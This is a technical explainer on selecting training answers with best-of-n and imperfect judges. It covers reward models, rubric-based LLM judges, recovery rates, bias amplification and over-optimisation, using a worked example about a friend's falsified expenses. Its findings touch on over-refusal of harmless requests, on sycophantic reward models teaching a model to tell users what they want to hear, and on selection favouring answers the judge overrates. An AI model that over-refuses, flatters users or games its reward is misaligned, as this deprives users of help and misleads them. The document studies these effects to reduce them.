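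The resulting o1 model was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both resisting attempts to extract harmful answers and answering harmless requests. This is good evidence that a developer can improve safety without making a model refuse more often. The comparison doesn't show how much the filtered examples contributed, because o1 also went through the reinforcement learning stage and differed from the other models in many other ways.

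*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied models trained on a stronger model's safety reasoning and traced the unsafe behaviour that remained after training to their base models. This suggests that a model can learn to reason from the policy and still keep some of its earlier tendencies.

### Good answers as examples

Examples can also guide the generator. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) addresses prompts on which the generator almost never writes a high-scoring answer. The method retrieves high-scoring answers to similar questions and has the generator rewrite them in the style the task needs. It then puts the rewritten examples in the prompt, samples n new answers and selects among them as usual. On safety and mathematics tests, the method gave better results for the same n and needed fewer candidates to reach a given level.

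Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, offer a partial explanation. They prove that a language model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, can weight earlier answers by their scores much as a reinforcement learning update would. The proof requires the model's weights to have particular values, so it doesn't show that existing models do this.

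Examples can also work better than broad instructions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tried both on models that had begun to misbehave after fine-tuning. An instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts helped modestly, while examples of good behaviour in the relevant area almost eliminated the problem in all but one case. But the instruction was very general, and a detailed policy like OpenAI's might have done better.

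For the expenses question, the examples could be strong answers about a colleague who lied on a CV and a relative who cheated on a benefits claim. A developer should vary the examples between samples, since using the same two every time could produce sixteen versions of the same answer.

In *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues have a judge combine the most useful parts of all the candidates into a new answer. If one candidate identifies the user's own exposure and another suggests a deadline for the friend, the combined answer can include both. But when the judge is a different model, part of the training text no longer comes from the generator.

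### Keeping harmless requests in the mix

A training set made up only of dangerous requests can teach a model to refuse whenever a question sounds dangerous. XSTest, a common test for this fault, includes safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Developers therefore need to include harmless requests that resemble the sensitive ones, and use a judge that rewards answering them. Alongside the expenses question, they might include a question from a user who wants to support a friend facing a fraud investigation, or who made an honest mistake on an expenses form.

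Some of these requests will have pass rates near 100%, so the sorting rule would discard them. A developer has reason to keep some anyway, because they are meant to preserve good behaviour while the other examples change the model.

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions can erode its existing safety training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured how adding more safety examples affects this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples. One automated judge scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 4, and another counted how often deliberate attacks produced an unsafe answer.

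| Safety examples added | Harm score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 51% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 39% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7% |

The first 250 examples lowered the harm score by 1.42, while the last 500 lowered it by 0.07. As the safety gains shrank, there was "a noticeable rise" in refusals of XSTest's harmless questions. The safety answers came from another language model, so the experiment is evidence about the mix of prompts rather than about self-training.

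Choosing the examples carefully reduced the number needed. With 150 refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm, the harm score fell to 1.19, compared with 1.48 for 150 random examples. A developer can add safety examples in small batches and check for refusals of harmless questions after each batch, stopping when further examples increase those refusals more than they improve safety. In this experiment, 250 to 350 examples, less than 2% of the training data, produced most of the safety gain.

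## Choosing a judge and testing whether it can pick the better answer

The candidates limit how much selection can improve the answer, and the judge determines how much of that improvement the developer gets. For a question like the one about the friend's expenses, the judge can be a safety classifier, a reward model, a language model given written criteria, a panel of such models, or people. Their costs differ by a factor of hundreds, and the more expensive judges aren't always better.

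### What each kind of judge can see

A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless. It takes little compute to run as a first filter, but harm is only a small part of what makes moral advice good or bad. Philosophers wrote the criteria for *MoReBench*, and fewer than 8% of those criteria are about avoiding harmful advice. The models' reasoning satisfied 72% to 86% of the criteria in that group, compared with 27% to 65% of the criteria about weighing considerations. None of the sixteen answers about the friend is harmful, so a safety classifier would pass them all and couldn't help choose among them.

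A reward model makes finer distinctions because it gives every answer a numerical score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five highly ranked reward models on pairs of options, one of which was marked as better. The models scored safe replies higher than unsafe ones 84% to 92% of the time, and conduct that follows a social norm higher than conduct that breaks it 88% to 95% of the time. On ETHICS, a test based on several theories of ethics, they scored the better option higher only 70% to 75% of the time. The model with the best score on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, did not come first in any of the three areas.

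Part of the weakness on ETHICS came from the prompt format. On one set of pairs, the same reward model chose the morally acceptable action 39% of the time with a generic question and 99.6% with an explicit instruction. Developers therefore need to test a reward model with the prompts they plan to use. Even with the right prompt, telling right conduct from wrong is probably easier than telling a thorough answer about the friend from a thin one.

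A language model can instead check each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This lets the developer define what counts as good, but the judge may give no credit for a consideration that the rubric leaves out. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) says it is extremely expensive to have people write such rubrics. But models can draft them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that rubrics by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the content of rubrics written by philosophers. A model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81%, which suggests that the test was lenient. The philosophers' rubrics also had faults. 44% of them broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, so someone other than the drafter should check each rubric, whether a person or a model drafted it.

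Human judges can notice considerations that nobody thought to write down, but they are slow. The table gives rough costs for judging 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

| Judge | What it can see | Cost for 160,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Harmful content | One pass of a model per answer |
| Reward model | Whatever its training comparisons rewarded | One pass of a model per answer, plus the comparisons |
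| Language model, one overall score | General quality, as its instructions describe it | About $290 |
| Language model, about 23 separate criteria | Whatever the rubric names | About $1,000 to $83,000 |
| Panel of language models | Much the same as its best member | The members' costs added together |
| People without special training | Anything they notice | About £80,000 |

The figure for an overall score comes from *Agreement Without Alignment*, for which Han and Kim (2026) paid $237 for 129,770 judgments, mostly of short texts. The range for separate criteria uses *MoReBench*'s 2025 prices for two judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5. The estimate for people assumes three minutes per answer and £9.95 an hour, the average pay for raters in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). On these assumptions, GPT-5 with a full rubric costs nearly as much as people.

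### Why a panel adds little

Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then k judges are worth

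k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. Even with endless similar judges, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On each of three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The tasks didn't involve ethics, but the pattern also appears when models compare chatbot answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and that changing the model family or the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. A developer with money for nine judges would usually do better to find the best one and spend the remaining money on testing it.

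### How judge quality scales the gain

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, derives a simple rule for what an imperfect judge gains. Take the answers to one prompt, and measure each answer's true quality q and its judge's score s in standard deviations from the prompt's average. Suppose that q and s are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then ρs. Best-of-n keeps the answer with the highest score, which averages E(n), the same figure as for the best of n under a perfect judge. The expected gain in true quality is therefore

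ρ × E(n).

| Correlation with quality (ρ) | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.27 gains 0.48 standard deviations by picking from sixteen answers, which is less than a perfect judge gains by picking from two. On the expenses question, where the generator averaged 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, the answer this judge selected from sixteen would average about 65 marks, compared with 78 for a perfect judge. Improving the judge can also help more than adding samples. With four candidates, raising the correlation from 0.27 to 0.50 gains slightly more than keeping the weaker judge and increasing the number of candidates to sixteen.

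Best-of-16 shifts the distribution of answers as far with a weak judge as with a strong one, by up to 1.84 nats. When the judge's scores track quality poorly, most of that shift is towards other features of the answers, and the model learns those features if the judge favours them consistently.

A judge's recovery is its gain over random choice divided by a perfect judge's gain over random choice. Under this rule, recovery equals ρ for any number of candidates. But real scores aren't normally distributed, and judges often give several answers the same score, so developers need to measure recovery directly.

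### A respectable correlation and a poor choice

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Three came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with a reference score for each answer.

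Across all prompts and answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which a developer might well accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and its recovery was 21.0%.

The overall correlation was higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. A judge's scores can reflect these differences even if it can't rank the answers to any one prompt. For example, a judge of moral advice might correctly give low scores to answers about whistleblowing and high scores to answers about thank-you notes, but still do no better than chance at choosing among the sixteen answers about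 the friend.

Ties made it even harder to pick the best answer. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In 99% of cases, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice between them was random. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because any adjustment that keeps their order leaves the same answers on top and tied answers still tied.

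Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery stays close to the within-prompt correlation, as the rule predicts, and the best judge recovers more than three times as much as the worst. Recovery also matched the correlation on 512 mathematics problems with an answer key, where the correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4.

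These prompts are general chat, not ethics, and the reference scores, which Landesberg took unchanged from the dataset, may not reflect human judgment. A companion paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), used GPT-5 as the reference on a nearly identical set of prompts. The recovery figures may therefore measure how closely models agree with each other. The gap between the two kinds of correlation is better supported than any single recovery figure, since it appeared for all five judges and on the mathematics problems.

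### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge can break ties by comparing answers in pairs. Landesberg asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% with single scores to 61.2%. When single scores had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, direct comparison usually picked that answer, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

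The test covered only choices between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery under both methods. With four candidates and every possible pair compared, the advantage of comparisons disappeared. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with single scores and 12.3% with comparisons, on 100 prompts. GPT-5's was 79.8% and 68.6%, on 40 prompts. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to test both methods on the actual task.

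Pairwise judges also find differences where none exist. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, but when they compared the answers directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. The researchers also rewrote the less preferred answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed 35% of the judges' pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences based on separate scores. If two answers about the friend are equally good, a forced choice will often favour the more confident one, so the model will learn to sound confident.

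The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with n. Scoring 16 answers individually takes 16 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament takes only 15 comparisons, but one wrong result can eliminate the best answer.

It may be more efficient to score each answer once and then rescore only the top ones. In a simulation on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer raised the rate of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when the result was close, raised it to 51.0% with fewer than half as many calls to the judge.

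### What gets through a pass/fail test

The lax judge described earlier kept a much worse set when good answers were rare. A formula gives the effect for any judge that passes or fails each answer. If p is again the share of the generator's answers that are good, a the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad ones that it accepts, the good share of the kept set, its purity, is

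pa / (pa + (1−p)b).

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If 30% of 1,000 samples are good, it keeps 270 good answers and 70 bad ones, so the kept set is 79% good. If only 2% are good, it keeps 18 good answers and 98 bad ones, so the kept set is 16% good. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but its recovery, the share of the gap between the original percentage of good answers and 100% that it closes, drops from 71% to 14%.

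Passing the test multiplies the odds that an answer is good by a/b, which is 9 for this judge. When good answers are rare, reducing b raises those odds far more than increasing a does.

| Good share of samples | Accepts 90% of good, 10% of bad | Accepts 100% of good, 10% of bad | Accepts 90% of good, 5% of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 17% | 27% |
| 12.5% | 56% | 59% | 72% |
| 30% | 79% | 81% | 89% |

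A stricter threshold usually rejects some good answers too, but it can be worthwhile. If only 2% of the samples were good, and the threshold accepted 45% of good answers and 1% of bad ones, 48% of the accepted answers would be good. The developer would need twice as many samples to get the same number of good answers.

If two judges like the first made independent errors, requiring an answer to pass both would multiply the odds that it is good by 9 twice, or by 81 in total. That would raise the share of good answers from 2% to 62%. Kohli's result suggests that models tend to accept the same bad answers, so the real improvement would be smaller.

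### How well models grade moral reasoning

*MoReBench* tested language models as graders of moral reasoning. Two experts checked three models' answers against the criteria for 100 scenarios, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. Language models then did the same task and were given an F1 score out of 100, which penalises both missing a satisfied criterion and crediting an unsatisfied one. GPT-5 scored 77.5, and gpt-oss-120b scored 76.3 at about an eightieth of the cost. All twelve judges in the main comparison scored at least 73, so paying more improved accuracy very little.

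A typical rubric has about 23 criteria, so a judge's errors on single criteria may partly cancel out over a whole answer. They won't cancel if the judge keeps making the same error, such as giving credit for merely mentioning a stakeholder. A single mistake can also reverse the order of similar candidates, such as two answers about the friend that differ on only three criteria.

A judge that reaches the same verdicts as people may still weigh the reasons differently. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* collected verdicts and supporting reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often matched the human majority's verdict, but they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and what people deserve. A judge could therefore agree with people that the user should report the friend and still prefer an answer whose reasons those people would find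 irrelevant.

Legal reasoning is similarly hard to judge because good arguments can reach different conclusions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared model judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model judges were consistent with a pattern shared by models but not with the annotators, so the paper warns against simply replacing people with a model judge.

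None of these studies measures recovery on several answers to the same moral question, so a developer has to measure how much of the possible gain a judge will deliver.

### Testing the judge

The test should use answers from the generator that will produce the training data, on the kinds of prompts the developer plans to use. An easier set of answers can make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg found that adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the similar answers. Several answers from one generator may be even harder to tell apart. In a pilot with a single generator, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was only 2.2%, though 24 prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate.

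The developer might sample four answers to each prompt and have three independent evaluators rank them. The evaluators shouldn't know which instructions produced an answer or how the judge scored it, and each should see the answers in a different random order. The judge then chooses among the same four answers. If it compares answers in pairs, it should see every pair in both orders, and a preference that changes with the order should count as a tie. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports such reversals in 32% of cases for a small judge and 12% to 15% for stronger ones.

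Rankings are enough to calculate recovery. Each answer's score is the share of the other three answers that the evaluators rank below it, so the best of the four scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Random choice averages 0.5, and a perfect judge averages 1. If the judge's picks average 0.65, it has gained 0.15 over random choice out of a possible 0.5, so recovery is 30%.

The developer should report recovery, the tie rate and the share of prompts on which the judge picked the best answer separately for each topic. A judge may do well on questions about honesty at work and no better than chance on questions about caring for a parent, and an average would hide this. Each topic needs enough prompts to estimate these figures precisely. Landesberg's 95% confidence interval for recovery was 18.9% to 23.3% with all 5,000 prompts labelled, and 17.3% to 29.1% with about 500. At three minutes per answer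 and £9.95 an hour, three evaluators could each rank four answers to each of 500 prompts for a total of about £3,000.

A judge that passes the test once may fail it later. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) warns that providers can change or withdraw a model without notice, even in the middle of a study. The generator also changes when the developer trains it. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a correction to a judge's scores on one model's answers. The correction also worked for three similar models, but the corrected scores for a deliberately unhelpful model were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer should therefore repeat at least a small version of the test whenever the judge or the generator changes.

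### When the evaluators disagree

A majority vote among the evaluators gives a single reference, but it can mislead where they disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three studies of model judges in software engineering, where people rated texts such as summaries of code. Overall, the judges did worse than a typical human rater, but they sometimes seemed to do better on the items people disputed most. A held-out human rater, put in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, showed the same apparent advantage. Choosing items because certain raters disagree makes those raters look unreliable, so any other rater looks better by comparison.

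They recommend grouping items by how far people agree and comparing the judge with a person within each group. The developer can leave out each evaluator in turn, see how often that person's top choice matches the others', and check whether the judge does as well. If a left-out evaluator matches the others only 40% of the time on questions about family loyalty, a judge that matches them 38% of the time performs about as well as a person could.

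Han and Kim tried to make five model judges agree with one another by having a model clarify the rubric clauses that divided them most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

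Letting more than one answer count as right is often better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives a method for testing judges on items with several correct ratings. For the expenses question, evaluators could mark every candidate they would accept, and the judge would be right if it picked any of them. The developer can also have the judge score only the parts the evaluators agree on, such as whether an answer addresses the user's own risk.

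Selection can still favour one side. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded answers to Thai bar exam questions. On points the grading rules didn't cover, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models graded as the majority did. According to the paper, choosing a judge for its agreement with such a panel builds in the majority's reading. To catch this, a developer can compare the verdicts in the kept answers with those the evaluators accept. If the evaluators split 60 to 40 on reporting the friend and 95% of the kept answers recommend it, the developer should restore the balance or disclose which side the training favours.

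## How selection magnifies a judge's biases

The selected answers can lean to one side even when the judge usually agrees with the evaluators, because two kinds of judging error affect selection differently. One is random error, where a judge might score one answer a few marks too low and the next a few marks too high, for reasons unrelated to their content. These errors reduce the gain from selection, but they have no common direction, so a model trained on the judge's picks doesn't learn them.

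A judge with a systematic error favors some feature of an answer, such as its length or a confident tone, on every prompt. That feature is therefore more common among the winners than among the candidates. Fine-tuning on the winners teaches the model whatever they have in common, including this feature.

### A bonus for sounding sure

Suppose a quarter of the generator's answers to the expenses question sound very confident, and these answers are on average no better or worse than the rest. As before, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 marks. The judge's score is the answer's true quality, plus 10 marks if the answer sounds very confident.

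Let p be the share of all answers that sound sure (0.25) and b the bonus in standard deviations (1). The share of winners that sound sure is

n·p ∫ φ(s − b) [(1 − p)Φ(s) + pΦ(s − b)]ⁿ⁻¹ ds,

where the square bracket is the chance that any one rival scores below s. The table compares this judge with a perfect one and with one whose errors have the same variance as the bonus but are purely random.

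| Candidates (n) | Winners that sound sure | Gain in marks, judge with the bonus | Gain in marks, random error | Gain in marks, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 45% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| 16 | 64% | 15.7 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| 64 | 77% | 20.9 | 21.5 | 23.4 |

At n = 16, the two flawed judges have recovery of 89% and 92%, so a developer who measured only recovery would think them equally good. But nearly two-thirds of the answers in the first judge's training set sound sure, while with the second judge the share stays at a quarter. If the bonus went to cautious wording instead, the arithmetic would be the same and the model would learn to hedge.

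The bias has more influence when the candidates are similar in quality. If the standard deviation of quality on a prompt is 5 marks instead of 10, the same bonus is worth two standard deviations, and 90% of the best-of-16 winners sound confident. A model's answers to a moral question are often similar, so even a modest bias can decide many of the choices.

### Values inherited from the base model

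Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the reward model keeps of the original model's values. They had ten highly ranked open reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models, score every entry in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best of something, such as the greatest thing ever, and half asked for the worst.

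The team then compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency or communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the models really favour those values. The differences were medium-sized, at about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten top-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

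A second word list bears on the expenses question. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care and loyalty higher. Changing the judge's base model might therefore change whether the kept answers favor reporting the friend or protecting him. The evidence for this is weaker, though, because the loyalty difference went the same way on negative prompts, when a real preference should have reversed it. The test also used one-word answers, which are very different from a page of advice.

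Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, before any reward training. They also trained reward models from both, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons reduced it substantially. But two reward models trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model. Adding a few thousand comparisons about ethics to an existing reward model therefore probably won't override the biases it inherited from its base model.

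### Length, hedging and agreement

Style biases are easier to measure on questions with known answers, because researchers can change the wording and keep the answer correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, four of them recent and highly ranked.

One test for length bias used mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one padded to nearly 480 words. The oldest reward model favoured the padded answer, the bias researchers have long reported. Several of the newer ones had the opposite fault and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

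The hedging test is similar to the worked example. Adding a short admission of uncertainty to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. This is worrying for moral advice, where uncertainty is often part of a good answer. Someone who has heard only the friend's confession doesn't know whether the manager has already found out, and a good answer should say so.

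Fein and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They used only questions that each model could answer correctly, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's mistake between 24% and 63% of the time. If a user writes "I'm inclined to keep quiet", a judge like this may favour candidates that recommend keeping quiet, and the trained model may learn to work out what users want to hear.

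In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people and preference models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. They also found that optimising answers against a preference model, including by best-of-n, sometimes made them less truthful.

Developers can remove some of these biases without retraining the judge. Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's internal activations on wordy and concise versions of the same answers, took the average difference as the direction that represents length, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. In best-of-64 selection on general chat prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only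 from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the length bias had little effect on accuracy there.

The same method failed for sycophancy because weakening the models' agreement with users who were wrong also weakened it with users who were right. Agreement is part of a correct answer whenever the user is right, so a single direction can't separate the two cases. The problem is harder on moral questions because evaluators may disagree about whether the user is right.

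### Over-selection

In the worked example, extra candidates always raised true quality, though by less than they should have. But true quality can also level off or fall when selection is too strong. This is called over-selection, and it happens when the generator occasionally writes an answer that the judge greatly overrates.

Suppose one answer in 100 cites an invented law that obliges the user to report the friend. The judge always ranks such an answer first, but the panel would give it only 40 marks. The judge ranks all other answers perfectly, and they average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10.

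| Candidates (n) | Chance that an answer with the invented law wins | Average marks of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60 |
| 4 | 4% | 69 |
| 16 | 15% | 72 |
| 64 | 47% | 63 |
| 256 | 92% | 44 |

Quality peaks at about 13 candidates, but the judge's scores keep rising. In a test with four candidates per prompt, the fault would show up on only one prompt in 25, so this judge would look excellent. Developers should therefore test a judge with as many candidates as they plan to use in training.

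Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people, had it label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then select with a small model and check the result against the gold standard as often as they liked. For best-of-n, the gain in gold-standard reward followed the curve

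gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence from the generator and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. At first the gain grows in proportion to d. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 16, or 1.84 nats, the whole gain would be gone at about 7.4 nats, which takes some 4,300 candidates.

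Recent experiments show the decline at much smaller n when the judge is weak. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality fell beyond 32 candidates when the reward model was trained on little data. It also cites an earlier study in which quality fell beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree.

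In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a general-purpose reward model to select the best of n answers from a small Llama model. On primary-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

### Why the theories disagree

Theorists agree that too large an n can do harm, but disagree about whether best-of-n is good enough when n is well chosen. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure success and the judge's error differently.

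*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al.) measures success by average true quality, and the judge's error by its mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. A judge can have a low average error and still make a large error on a rare answer. If the root-mean-square error is ε, an answer that appears once in n draws could be overrated by as much as ε√n. With ε at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.2 for an answer that appears once in 16 draws and 0.4 for one that appears once in 64. Best-of-n is likely to draw such an answer and choose it.

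The loss from judging errors can therefore grow with √n, while the loss from not having found a good answer shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The best n balances the two. Even at that n, the guaranteed loss for best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. Leaving constants aside, a judging error of ε = 0.05 gives a loss of 0.14 for best-of-n and 0.05 for the best possible method.

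Their alternative is deliberately pessimistic about high scores. It gives an answer with judge's score r̂ the weight

max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β)

and samples answers in proportion to these weights. The method calculates the threshold λ so that the weights average 1, and the developer sets β. Answers that score below λ are never chosen, and above it the weight rises in a straight line, so a slightly higher score brings only a slightly better chance. There is also a ceiling on how much likelier any answer can become, and drawing more candidates doesn't raise it. The developer can therefore use more computation without selecting any harder.

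Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on primary-school mathematics, with 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because they used the best β for each case but fixed n at a very high value.

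*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses among the n candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(β·r̂). Here r̂ is the judge's score converted to a percentile among the generator's answers, written as a fraction from 0 to 1. An answer at the 95th percentile is 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one at the 85th if β is 8, and about 600 times as likely if β is 64. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

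For best-of-n, the upper limit on the loss depends on the judge's largest single error. For soft selection, it depends on an average that gives extra weight to large errors, plus a penalty for sometimes passing over the top answer. Soft selection should therefore help when the judge makes a few very large errors and hurt when the judge is accurate. Comparing upper limits doesn't prove which method does better in a given case.

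Aminian and colleagues tested selection from up to 256 candidates on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and used a language model to rate the results. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening the selection reduced the damage. But harmlessness stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 with the weak reward model at every setting, while with a strong one it rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8, a far larger gain than softening produced.

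Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n by changing the measures of success and of the judge's error. Block also co-wrote the paper they answer. Like Gui and colleagues, they hold that people's comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much, so success should be measured by the win rate against the generator's ordinary answers. For the same reason, they measure the judge's error by how often it is wrong about which of two ordinary answers is better.

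Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so it can multiply the judge's rate of disagreement with evaluators by at most n. If the judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary pairs, it can be wrong about at most 16% of comparisons between a best-of-16 winner and an ordinary answer. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method can guarantee a much better win rate than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and show that the pessimistic method can do much worse by this measure. Real judges of moral answers disagree with evaluators far more often than 1% of the time, so these limits are more useful for understanding how the risk grows than for estimating its size.

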